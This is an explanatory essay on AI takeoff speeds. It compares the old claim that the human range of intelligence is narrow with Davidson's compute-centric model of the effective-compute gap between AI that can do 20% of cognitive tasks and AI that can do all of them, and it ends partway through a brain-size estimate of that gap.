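# The effective-compute gap between partial and full automation, and the claim that the human range of intelligence is narrow

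## The claim that the village idiot and Einstein are close together

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a substantial part of human mental work to doing all of it. Some forecasters expect it to last decades, while others expect months or less. A takeoff that short would leave governments, companies and workers very little time to adjust.

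The narrow-human-range argument is an old argument for a short gap. The claim is that all humans lie close together on any objective scale of intelligence, so a machine that has reached the level of the weakest human has almost caught up with the strongest, and will pass everyone in between with little further effort or time. The human range is the span from the weakest to the strongest human performance, either on a single task such as chess or in general. The argument concerns the general range.

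In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson built a model of AI takeoff around a number that plays a similar role. The model uses effective compute, which is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms relative to those of 2020. Physical compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train the system, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation by a computer. Multiplying by efficiency accounts for improvements in algorithms, which let the same amount of arithmetic produce a better system. A run of 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 1e25 FLOP of effective compute. Forecasters usually measure these quantities in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each of which is a factor of ten.

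Davidson defines the effective-compute gap as how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20%. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, but anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible on the same account. That range is wide enough to question how much of the estimate comes from measurement and how much from the older intuition about idiots and geniuses.

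### Two charts and an argument

The best-known version of this intuition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *My Childhood Role Model*, a blog post from May 2008, he describes two charts, each a horizontal line with no numbers on it. The first has the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right, which is the scale people use in everyday life, where they deal only with other people. The second is longer and has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The village idiot and Einstein are side by side, and the line continues to the right of them.

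Yudkowsky justifies the longer line by anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he likens any remaining genetic differences to tweaks to an engine. He claims that the distance from the village idiot to a chimpanzee is far greater, but anatomy alone cannot show that. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog where the post first appeared, remarked that mice have the same three parts, so by this reasoning the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny too.

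Yudkowsky gave a better reason in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). If a complex organ needs ten genes working together, and each is present independently in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 will have the complete set, so natural selection can do almost nothing to favor the organ. Complex machinery can evolve only if each new part builds on parts that are already common, and eventually every member of the species has all of it. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. The differences between people must therefore be fairly shallow. Yudkowsky concludes that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein "fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human".

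Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. All humans share one brain design.
2. So they differ little on an objective scale of intelligence.
3. So little work separates a machine at the weakest human level from a machine at the strongest.
4. So AI will cross the human range fast.

Each "so" relies on an unstated assumption, and the chart makes these assumptions easy to miss because a short stretch of line can represent several things at once.

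### Room, effort and time

It can stand for headroom, meaning how much intelligence is possible above Einstein, which is the reading the post dwells on. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at the chart and objected, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." This astonished Yudkowsky, who had always pictured the right-hand side as the place for a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet. The post's other examples of what might belong there come from novels, and Yudkowsky concedes that reasoning from them is a fallacy.

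The case for headroom above human intelligence rests on signs that the human brain is badly suited to abstract work. The similarity of human brains doesn't support it, because people could all be much alike and also be close to the best that is possible. The brain evolved for hunting and for arguing over how to divide meat, and most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Yudkowsky (2013) develops this point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and adds that nobody knows of a reason why building better minds should become sharply harder just past the human level. This is a respectable case for headroom, but it doesn't measure the distance between the village idiot and Einstein.

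The short distance between the village idiot and Einstein can also represent the effort needed to turn a machine with the village idiot's abilities into one with Einstein's, including research, computing power and redesign. Davidson's gap is a measure of this kind. The brain design that humans share is relevant to this effort only if a small difference between two brains means that an engineer could bridge it with little work, and the early critics attacked that inference.

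In his chapter, Yudkowsky imagines an "AI arrow" creeping up the scale of intelligence past mice and chimpanzees, while onlookers go on calling AI dumb because it can't yet talk fluently or write scientific papers. The arrow then moves from below the village idiot to above Einstein in about a month. Yudkowsky did not find this exact scenario plausible, mainly because an AI that rewrites its own code would not advance at a steady creep. Part of the jump would be an illusion, since even regular progress will come as a shock if everything below the dullest human looks equally dull. Converting an estimate of effort into a date also requires knowing how fast the effort accumulates, and human brains provide no information about that.

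The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wider public in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Brundage's (2015) review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. This claim is about headroom, but the book goes on to argue that a fast or moderate takeoff deserves serious attention, while allowing that a slow one remains possible.

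Bostrom also supplied a formula, and it shows what the chart leaves out. The growth of a system's intelligence depends on "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it:

rate of growth = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

If recalcitrance and optimization power stay constant across the human range, the time a machine takes to cross it equals the width of the range multiplied by recalcitrance and divided by optimization power. The chart shows only the width, and a narrow range can still take a long time to cross if each step is hard enough.

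Some of Bostrom's early readers noticed the gap. Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, ran an online reading group on the book. In its session on the speed of takeoff, *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics* (2014), a commenter responded to Bostrom's warning that observers may fail to notice growth in a system that still seems dumb. The commenter said the warning explains how people could mistake easy progress for hard progress, but gives no reason to think progress will be easy.

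### Slow cars and faulty brains

Grace made the most damaging objection in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), using the analogy of a yard full of rocket cars that all look the same. Some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl, but a slow one may simply have a broken fuel tank. It already contains nearly all the design work for a fast car, so an afternoon of tinkering will fix it. A new car that someone is building, and that is still slower than any in the yard, contains no such work, and Grace puts the time needed to make it fast at two centuries. The similarity of the cars in the yard therefore doesn't show that the new car will be fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

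The same may hold for brains. The cleverest people may have better-made copies of the design everyone shares, rather than a better design. Grace gives the extreme example of a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living person's. Machines surpassed dead humans years ago, but nobody took this as a sign that they were about to surpass living ones.

A mechanism from genetics supports the objection. Every generation brings new mutations, many of them harmful. Selection removes the harmful ones at a rate that depends on how much they reduce fitness, so a population settles at a level where they are removed as fast as they arise. If many of these mutations impair thinking, people will always differ in intelligence, by an amount that depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the damage done by a typical mutation. That amount does not depend on how hard it is to design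 a better brain. We would see geniuses and dullards whether the next improvement in design was trivial or nearly impossible, so we can infer little about its difficulty from the fact that both exist.

Grace allowed that human variation would still be informative if the harm from a single mutation tended to match the difficulty of designing an equivalent improvement. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* mentions other findings that would help. For instance, if people became much cleverer by spending more energy on thought, that would suggest that larger minds bring large gains.

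The faulty-machine objection draws on the same biology as Yudkowsky's chapter. If all complex machinery is universal in the species, then the village idiot has it too, and what separates the idiot from Einstein may well be small defects. The narrow-human-range argument goes through if a machine could reach the idiot's level only by having the full human machinery in some form, because little would then remain to be done. A machine that got there by some cruder route would be like the home-made car. Facts about human brains cannot settle which of these describes an AI system. The objection therefore removes a reason to expect a quick crossing but gives no reason to expect a slow one, and it does not bear on headroom.

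AI Impacts also disputes the claim that people differ little, at least if the scale measures performance. It cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. The people in these comparisons had all made it into a demanding field, so the spread across the whole population should be wider. But productivity also reflects training, persistence and luck, and AI Impacts says it cannot tell how much of the spread comes from general ability. The evidence therefore counts against a narrow range of performance among people, but it is much weaker evidence about how much their brains differ.

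### Alexander's attempts at a reconciliation

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had believed the argument, and in 2017 he tried to work out why it seemed to fail. His essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* begins with a strong version of the argument, with dates attached. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, then for all anyone knows it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. The board game Go had seemed to support this, because as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later one defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But Grace had gathered records from several games, and in most of them machines had taken decades to get from mediocre human play to the best.

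Alexander was unsure what to make of harmful mutations as an explanation. They account for differences between people, but Alexander thought the difference between a mouse and an average person must still be immeasurably greater than that between an average person and Einstein. If so, machines should spend most of their time below the human range, whatever causes the variation within it.

Chess may be a poor test of how wide the human range is, since brains did not evolve to play it. Alexander imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations a second however fast the computer is. A bad chess player may likewise be able to use very little of a powerful brain for chess, while a master has found a way to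 use much more. The human range in chess would then be wide because people differ in their access to their own abilities, and the range on tasks that brains evolved for could still be narrow. Alexander then raises driving as a counterexample. It depends on recognising objects and coordinating movement, which brains evolved to do, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

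Alexander also considered that "human level" might be an average over very uneven skills. A self-driving car of the time had faster reflexes than any person and never got lost, but it could fail when there was ice or an animal on the road. A machine might seem to linger in the human range while being far above people on some parts of the task and far below them on others. Alexander accepted that this happens, but could not see why the averages should fall within the human range so often.

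The remaining possibility is that the chart is wrong and the human range is vast. Suppose that on some zoological scale a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Every human still outranks every chimpanzee, as we would expect, but most of the distance from mouse to Einstein lies within the human range. At a steady pace, a project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score would need roughly fifty more to pass Einstein's. The mutations also fit this picture, because the full human design is so far above other animals that a person can fall a long way short of it and still be well ahead of a chimpanzee.

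This would fit the record from games, but Alexander pointed out an awkward consequence. If evolution produced such a large range in such a short time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. AI could then cross even a wide human range quickly. Alexander noted that the AI of the day did not scale up so easily, since each better chess program had taken a lot of work, and he ended the essay without finding another explanation. The essay is more useful for its candidate explanations than for any verdict, but it does show that a wide range could be crossed quickly and a narrow one slowly.

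### One model on two scales

Much of the disagreement over how wide the human range of intelligence is may only be about which scale to measure it on. Suppose one person holds that Einstein is barely more intelligent than the village idiot, but that scientific output rises so steeply with intelligence that this small difference multiplies output a thousandfold. Another holds that Einstein is a thousand times as intelligent, and that output is proportional to intelligence. Both views predict the same output from every person, so no observation of what people achieve can tell them apart.

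Bostrom's formula behaves the same way. If we relabel the scale so that the human range covers a hundred points instead of ten, each point takes a tenth as much work, so the total work and the time stay the same. We therefore can't infer anything about takeoff from the range being "narrow" until somebody specifies how much work a point takes.

In a comment on Overcoming Bias when the post appeared, Anna Salamon wrote that the axis might measure either how much design effort a mind requires or what that mind can accomplish. On the first measure, Salamon thought it obvious that the distance from chimpanzee to human is far greater than any distance between humans, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. Salamon found this less obvious on the second measure, particularly on a linear scale of technological achievement. Yudkowsky agreed that the two scales were different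 and that the second was less clear-cut, but doubted that the resulting charts would differ as much as the commenters supposed. A scale that counts how often a mind has invented general relativity would place Einstein far above other people. Yudkowsky wanted a scale that would look natural from some non-human point of view and that measured what produces the achievements rather than the achievements themselves.

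Preferring one natural scale over another is understandable, but it doesn't measure the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. A different scale can easily reverse the picture. To explain slow and fast takeoff, Alexander's own *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) invents a scale on which rats score 10, the village idiot 60 and Einstein 200, and warns in capital letters that IQ does not really work like this. On that scale, the human range is 140 points wide and the gap between rat and village idiot is only 50, the reverse of what Yudkowsky drew.

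The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and doubt that any single scale can measure intelligence. They treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Reducing that ability to one number requires choosing which kinds of task to include and how much each should count. For any scheme that gives a system a precise score, there will be another that is about as reasonable and gives a very different score. This may matter little when comparing humans, because people who are good at one kind of test tend to be good at others. It matters more for machines, which can be superhuman at one task and hopeless at the next. Such a machine has no definite position on Yudkowsky's line, so there is no definite moment when it passes the village idiot or Einstein.

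### Units, endpoints and a rate

Using a scale of inputs avoids part of this problem. If one system needs a hundred times the training compute of another, that ratio is the same under any definition of intelligence. The verbal argument had no such unit. It described distances between brain designs, and no one had said how to convert them into research, money or FLOP.

The claim also lacked defined endpoints. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh complained that arguments of this kind leave unclear whether a machine has to exceed the average human or the cleverest person who ever lived before growth runs away. The bottom of the range is no better defined. AI Impacts points out that some people in comas fail at almost every cognitive task, and that on most tasks there are people at every level between complete incapacity and the world champion. The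 width of the range therefore depends on where one places the village idiot. For an employer or a government, a more useful starting point would be the level at which AI can take over a stated share of real work.

Finally, the argument did not specify how fast effort grows or how much ability a given amount of effort produces. Yudkowsky came to see the need for such rates. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* proposes that each side in the dispute write down its curve for the returns on investment in intelligence, in a form that the historical record could prove wrong. Yudkowsky gave informal reasons to expect large returns, but left the curves themselves as an open problem.

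## How the compute gap sets the speed of takeoff in Davidson's model

Yudkowsky had asked for curves that the historical record could prove wrong. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, supplies such curves for the years in which AI takes over human mental work. Its model treats takeoff as a distance that AI developers cover at some speed. The distance is the effective-compute gap, and the speed is how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows.

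Davidson varied the model's many inputs one at a time to see which mattered most for takeoff speed. The gap had the second-largest effect, after the total effective compute needed to train AI that can do everything.

### Tasks, wages and workflows

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. That covers nearly all office work and much manual work. For example, a plumber does cognitive tasks when interpreting how a leak looks and sounds and when choosing how to fix it.

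To say that AI can do 20% of such tasks, one has to decide how much each task counts. The full analysis, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, weights them by pay:

weight of a task = what people earn while doing it ÷ what people earn in total

An hour of a surgeon's diagnosis therefore counts for more than an hour of a clerk's filing, and a task that millions of people do counts for more than one that a handful do. The weights are fixed at their 2020 values. If they changed over time, "20% of tasks" would mean something different every year. Tasks tend to lose economic importance once machines do them cheaply, as happened with growing food, while work that resists automation, such as health care and teaching, gains importance.

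The model defines full automation by the tasks of 2020, but people will be doing new kinds of work by the time AI matures, and AI that can do every 2020 task may fail at some of them. Davidson replies that a new task is often an old one put to a new use, so the model can represent it by giving more weight to the tasks that AI can't yet do. This reply is reasonable, but Davidson grants that the objection still has some force, which makes "100%" a vaguer endpoint than it sounds.

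The definition also requires that AI "readily" perform a task, meaning that using AI for it would be profitable after some engineering and changes to workflows, and that an organization could finish those changes within a year if it made them a priority. A system that could draft contracts only after a law firm spent five years reorganizing would not qualify.

The gap ends at AGI (artificial general intelligence), which here means one or more AI systems that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It starts with AI that can do 20% of these tasks, a threshold Davidson calls fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world. Davidson estimates that AI at the 20% threshold would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100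 trillion a year, roughly half of that goes to workers, and the AI would do a fifth of their work.

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI takes 1e36 FLOP of effective compute and training AI at the 20% mark takes 1e32, which gives the factor of 10,000. The evidence for that factor is a mix of weak clues from biology and machine learning.

AI can perform a task once somebody has trained a capable enough system, but it can automate the task only if there are also enough chips to run copies in place of everyone who does it now. Davidson defines the gap by the tasks AI can perform, but measures the length of takeoff by the tasks it could automate. This seldom makes much difference, because training a system takes far more compute than running it. On Davidson's best guesses, the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time anyone had trained the first. Neither measure covers how much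 AI firms and governments adopt, which could lag by years.

### Dividing the distance by the speed

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Software here means algorithmic efficiency, and FLOP per dollar measures the quality of the hardware. Because the three multiply, their growth rates add. With the gap in OOMs and growth in OOMs per year, the length of takeoff is

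takeoff time = gap ÷ (growth of software + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending)

The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%, for a total of 110%. These rates compound continuously, so effective compute triples each year, which is a little under half an OOM. A gap of 6 OOMs would then take 13 years to cross.

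For the real estimate, Davidson first asks how fast people could increase the three quantities without help from AI. The answer depends on "wake-up", when companies and governments grasp what AI is worth and start investing accordingly. In the model this happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, so it comes before takeoff begins.

After wake-up, software improves at 31% a year. FLOP per dollar doubles every three years at first and then faster, as research money accumulates. Spending on the largest training run initially grows at 97% a year, which is possible only while a developer can claim a larger share of existing chips. Davidson thinks one run could use at most about a tenth of the world's computing capacity. Once the largest run reaches that limit, spending can grow only as fast as the supply of chips, at about 22% a year.

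Effective compute therefore grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and about 0.4 later. A 4-OOM gap takes about 8 years to cross, an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, if developers cover one OOM by claiming a larger share of chips and the other three at 0.4 OOMs a year. The same gap would take 11 to 15 years under the slower growth in *Bio Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, which Davidson's model extends.

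Takeoff time falls more than proportionally as the gap shrinks, because developers have less distance to cover and can cover a larger fraction of it at the higher speed. A 2-OOM gap would take only two or three years, because developers could cover half of it by claiming a larger share of chips.

The growth rate of effective compute is no better measured than the size of the gap. The figure of 22% a year for chip production, for example, is based on chip makers' revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the growth of munitions output in the Second World War. Davidson's report describes these growth estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

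### From eight years to three

The 8-year figure comes from what Davidson calls a toy model. The Full Takeoff Model replaces it with a simulation that recalculates investment, research and automation at each step. Epoch AI, a research group, wrote the code for Davidson. Epoch's paper *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can rerun the simulation with other inputs.

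Some of the simulation's additions slow takeoff. For example, new chips join the world's existing stock only gradually. With these delays but without AI automation, takeoff at the best-guess inputs lengthens from 8 years to about 12.

Automation then more than halves it. If AI takes over a share *f* of the tasks in some activity, the people who did them can move to the remaining tasks, each of which then gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as many workers. As long as AI matches the old output on its own tasks, total output rises by that factor: 1.25 when AI does 20% of tasks, 2 when it does half and 4 when it does three quarters. Output can rise further if AI produces much more on its tasks than people did, but the tasks that people still do limit the gain. On Davidson's best guess about this bottleneck, unlimited AI labor could multiply output by at most the cube of the same factor, which is about 2,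 8 and 64 in these three cases.

The same reasoning applies to research on chips and algorithms. AI that does half of the research tasks at least doubles the pace of research. Effective compute then grows faster, which lets AI do more of the tasks. With this feedback loop, the best-guess takeoff falls to about 5 years.

The last step accounts for uncertainty about the inputs with a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The median takeoff is about 3 years, shorter than the best guess for two reasons. First, the analysis rejects draws that imply AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks, which lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. Second, many draws make AI research easier to automate than other work, so AI is already speeding up its own development by the start of takeoff.

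| Calculation | Gap | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, human investment only | 4 OOMs | 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model without AI automation | 4 OOMs | 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model at best-guess inputs | 4 OOMs | 5 years |
| Monte Carlo median | 3.3 OOMs | 3 years |

Takeoff times vary widely around the median. A tenth of the runs that reach AGI by 2100 have a takeoff of less than ten months, and another tenth take more than 12 years. Davidson also gives personal probabilities, which allow for sudden jumps in ability and for practical delays that the model leaves out. They have the same median of 3 years but a wider range, with a 10% chance of takeoff in under four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median takeoff of 3.6 years and AGI in 2045, compared with 2.9 years and 2043 in Davidson's summary, but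 these differences are small relative to the spread.

### Faster growth than the model assumed

By Epoch's figures, effective compute has recently grown about 12-fold a year, or 1.1 OOMs, which is roughly double the toy model's average. At that pace, developers would cross a 4-OOM gap in under four years, even if AI gave them no further help.

Part of the difference was deliberate. Most measurements available to Davidson showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson assumed a historical doubling time of 2.5 years for the algorithms that matter for AGI, and called the assumption conservative. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson cites an Epoch estimate of 10 months for image-recognition algorithms. If software for AGI improved that fast, the later phase of the toy model would run at about 0.6 OOMs a year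 instead of 0.4, and takeoff would last about 5 years instead of 8.

However, 12-fold growth shouldn't simply be put into the formula, because the formula uses the speed during takeoff, and the measured rate describes the years before it, or at most its beginning. According to the same post, much recent progress came from using a growing share of the world's chips for training, and that share can only grow so far. The more it grows before AI can do 20% of tasks, the less it can grow while developers cross the gap. The measurements are good evidence that Davidson's assumed rate of software progress was too slow, but weaker evidence about the average speed over all 4 OOMs.

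### How one number becomes a curve

The simulation needs values for the effective compute required to automate 6% of tasks, or 35%, or 80%. Nobody has measured these values, so the model derives the whole curve from the AGI training requirement and the gap, using a fixed procedure in its code.

The code calls the AGI requirement "top" and defines a "unit" as the seventh root of the gap:

unit = gap^(1/7)

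It then sets the requirement at six points and draws straight lines between them on a logarithmic scale. The requirement is top for all tasks, top ÷ unit^4 for 50% of tasks, top ÷ unit^7 for 20%, top ÷ unit^8.5 for 10%, and top ÷ unit^9.5 for 5%. The curve reaches 0% of tasks at top ÷ unit^10.5.

The gap runs from the compute AI needs to do 20% of tasks to the compute needed for AGI, and it is made up of seven equal units. If AGI requires 10^36 FLOP and the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, each unit is 4/7 of an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.7. AI can then do 20% of all tasks at 10^32 FLOP and half at about 10^33.7 FLOP. It can do none below 10^30 FLOP.

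Going from 0% to 20% always takes half as many OOMs as going from 20% to 100%. Each extra OOM tends to add more tasks than the one before. In this example, it adds about 9 percentage points at the bottom of the curve and about 22 at the top. Davidson thought this pattern very likely because the latest OOMs of training had added so few economically useful tasks.

The relative lengths of the two stretches are less well founded. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson writes that the lower stretch is probably as long as the upper one, or longer. The code makes it half as long as the upper one because a longer stretch would conflict with what AI could already do. Suppose AGI required 1e30 FLOP and both stretches were 4 OOMs. AI could then have done about 1% of tasks at 1e22 FLOP, but developers had already used 3e24 in one run, and AI revenue was far below the value of even 1% of the world's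 cognitive work. The part of the curve that determines when investors start spending heavily on AI therefore has a shape that Davidson considers unlikely, though he suspected that the exact shape mattered much less than the size of the gap.

### An objection to the curve

One critic who read the code showed that the shape can matter a lot. Suppose someone still expects language models to manage the first 20% of tasks with as much compute as they had predicted, but now thinks the rest will take enormous training runs in which AI learns by trial and error. This person raises the AGI requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and the gap from 4 OOMs to 7, which leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP.

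Making AGI harder in the model also makes easy tasks easier, although nothing in this change of mind concerns them. The unit has grown to a full OOM, and the code uses it to space out the points below 20% as well as those above. The requirement for 5% of tasks therefore falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. As a result, wake-up arrives about two and a half years sooner, and investment also rises sooner.

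The critic proposed a curve that removes this link. It sets the requirements for automating less than 20% of tasks as fixed fractions of the requirement for 20%: about 14% of it for a tenth of tasks, 3.7% for a twentieth and 1% for none. The requirement for half of all tasks becomes a weighted average of the requirements for 20% and 100%. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, this curve is almost identical to the original, and the two diverge only when the inputs change.

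| Share of tasks | Both curves: AGI at 10^36, gap of 4 OOMs | Davidson's curve: AGI at 10^39, gap of 7 OOMs | Critic's curve: AGI at 10^39, gap of 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 | 10^36.7 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |
| 0% | 10^30 | 10^28.5 | 10^30 |

With the harder AGI, takeoff lasts about 8.6 years on Davidson's curve and 11 years on the critic's. On the critic's curve, the early milestones stay where they were, as the person who changed their mind would expect.

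The critic also tried the opposite case, in which a trick turns AI that can do 20% of tasks into AGI with almost no extra compute. The requirement for 20% of tasks stays at 10^32 and the AGI requirement falls to about the same level, so the gap nearly disappears. Davidson's curve also raises the requirements for the easiest tasks, those below the 20% mark, to about 10^32. This delays wake-up by three years, even though nothing has made those tasks harder, and AGI arrives only a little over a year sooner. On the critic's curve, wake-up does not move and AGI arrives 3.4 years sooner. Takeoff is about equally short on both curves, lasting a little over nine months on Davidson's and about a month longer on the critic's.

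The original has some merit. If tasks above the 20% mark need similar amounts of compute, perhaps those below it do too, and then one number should stretch or squeeze the whole curve. But this is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence, and anyone who uses the model to compare different gaps implicitly accepts it.

### Slower takeoff, earlier AGI

If the effective compute required for AGI is held fixed, a larger gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because the gap can then grow only by lowering the requirement for partial automation.

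If AGI requires 10^36 FLOP and the gap is 2 OOMs, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^34 and investors wake up at about 10^33.3. If the gap is 6 OOMs, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^30 and investors wake up at about 10^28. With the wider gap, investors wake up and AI starts to speed up research more than 5 OOMs earlier. Takeoff from 20% to 100% lasts longer, but the earlier investment and AI's help with research make AGI arrive sooner. Davidson concludes that AGI will probably arrive by 2060 unless it needs very large training runs and the gap is also narrow.

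This result depends on the link between the gap and the early tasks, but not only on the strange part of that link. On any sensible curve, if AI can do 20% of tasks with less compute, it will start to help sooner.

The critic's deeper complaint is that this result comes from changing the gap while holding every other input fixed. It describes the real world only if the causes of a slow takeoff are independent of the other things that delay AGI, and they may well not be. Takeoff might be slow, for example, because AI is hard to fit into complicated work. The same difficulty could make AI a poor substitute for human researchers and weaken demand for AI that is expensive to run. The critic modelled this by widening the gap to 7 OOMs, tightening the bottleneck from unautomated research tasks and removing the option of compensating for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer. AGI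 then came later than at Davidson's best guesses, although its training requirement had not changed.

The critic is right about this. Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis does link some inputs, so that a high AGI requirement tends to come with a large gap. But the claim that slower takeoff means earlier AGI assumes that only the gap changes. The claim describes that one mechanism correctly, but whether a slow takeoff means AGI is closer depends on why takeoff is slow.

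### What the gap shares with the older argument

In both the narrow-human-range argument and Davidson's model, AI gets from one level of ability to another quickly because the distance between them is short. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* says takeoff could take less than a year, partly because AGI may not be much harder to develop than AI that can do 20% of tasks, and partly because AI will probably be improving quickly by then. The first reason plays the same role as the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein in the narrow-human-range argument. Neither argument requires a sudden leap, because smooth progress can cover a short distance before anyone has had time to react.

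Davidson's gap runs between two shares of paid work, whereas the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is a difference in how well two people think. Davidson's upper endpoint is the level of a competent professional. AI at the 20% mark need not resemble a dull person, since it might be far better than any human at a fifth of the work and useless at the rest.

Davidson illustrates the problem with a drawing by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and AI is a rising tide. Arithmetic and chess lie low, while science and art stand on high ground. If each region's area represents its economic value, the gap is how much more effective compute it takes to flood the whole landscape than to flood a fifth of it. Yudkowsky's line cannot show this variation between abilities. But the model still uses a single scale, like the water level in the drawing, because it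 determines what AI can do from the size of the largest training run. Davidson says a skeptic can treat the percentage of tasks as an arbitrary one-dimensional scale. The model's scale, however, measures effective compute, and developers can count and buy at least the physical part of that input.

Davidson also estimates the speed separately. The verbal argument relied almost entirely on the short distance, but under Bostrom's formula a narrow range could still take a long time to cross if each step was hard. The model addresses this by measuring distance in effective compute, the resource developers have to accumulate, so a harder step is by definition one that takes more of it. Distance and speed are still not fully separate, because a wider gap means developers can cover a smaller fraction of it by claiming a larger share of chips, and it also changes how soon AI begins to help with research.

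Davidson's model represents the gap as a number, so a reader who believes it is wide can enter a large value and see how long takeoff would take. Yudkowsky's chart doesn't allow this, because it was drawn to show that the village idiot and Einstein are close together. Davidson allows a gap of 8 OOMs, which would take 16 years to cross at the toy model's average speed. The full model seldom produces such a slow takeoff, and Davidson found it hard to get one longer than ten years without assuming that AGI requires at least 1e38 FLOP.

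The gap resembles the chart, but the model's documented sources are different. Davidson presents the model as an extension of *Bio Anchors*, and the *Takeoff speeds report* as a quantitative framework for Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He credits Yudkowsky with identifying several of the right factors, such as the returns to better algorithms, but objects that Yudkowsky never turns them into a length of time. In Davidson's reading, everything Yudkowsky argues there is compatible with a takeoff of one year or of thirty. The report also links to AI Impacts' work on the human range, citing the finding that machines took decades to cross that range in board games, which counts against a fast takeoff.

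Davidson notes that some of the evidence for the size of the gap does assume that intelligence lies on one dimension. This evidence compares people with larger and smaller brains, and humans with chimpanzees, and it suggests that the gap is small.

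## Evidence from brain size in humans and other animals

The smallest estimates of the effective-compute gap come from biology. People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, and humans have larger brains than chimpanzees or rats. If brain size indicates how much computation a brain does, we can roughly estimate the gap by comparing a brain that could do very little paid work with one that could do nearly all of it.

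For human brains, this comparison is a quantitative version of the narrow-human-range argument. Davidson assumes that the human range of general intelligence covers the gap between partial and full automation, measures that range in IQ points, and converts the points into compute.

### From IQ points to compute

Davidson sets out the calculation in the *Takeoff speeds report* and credits most of it to Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety. It goes like this:

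1. People with 10% more brain volume score about 4.5 IQ points higher on average. Davidson reached this figure after a few hours with the published studies.
2. A brain's volume is proportional to the computation it does per second, so 10% more computation also adds 4.5 points.
3. An AI model gains just as much when it becomes 10% bigger, where size again means computation per second.
4. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, since 1.1 multiplied by itself 24 times is roughly 10. It therefore adds 24 × 4.5 points, or about 110.
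5. Training compute grows with the square of model size, so a model ten times bigger takes 100 times the compute.
6. Going from an IQ of 45 to an IQ of 155, a rise of 110 points, takes a mind from less than 20% of cognitive tasks to nearly all of them.

The gap is then a factor of 100, or 2 OOMs.

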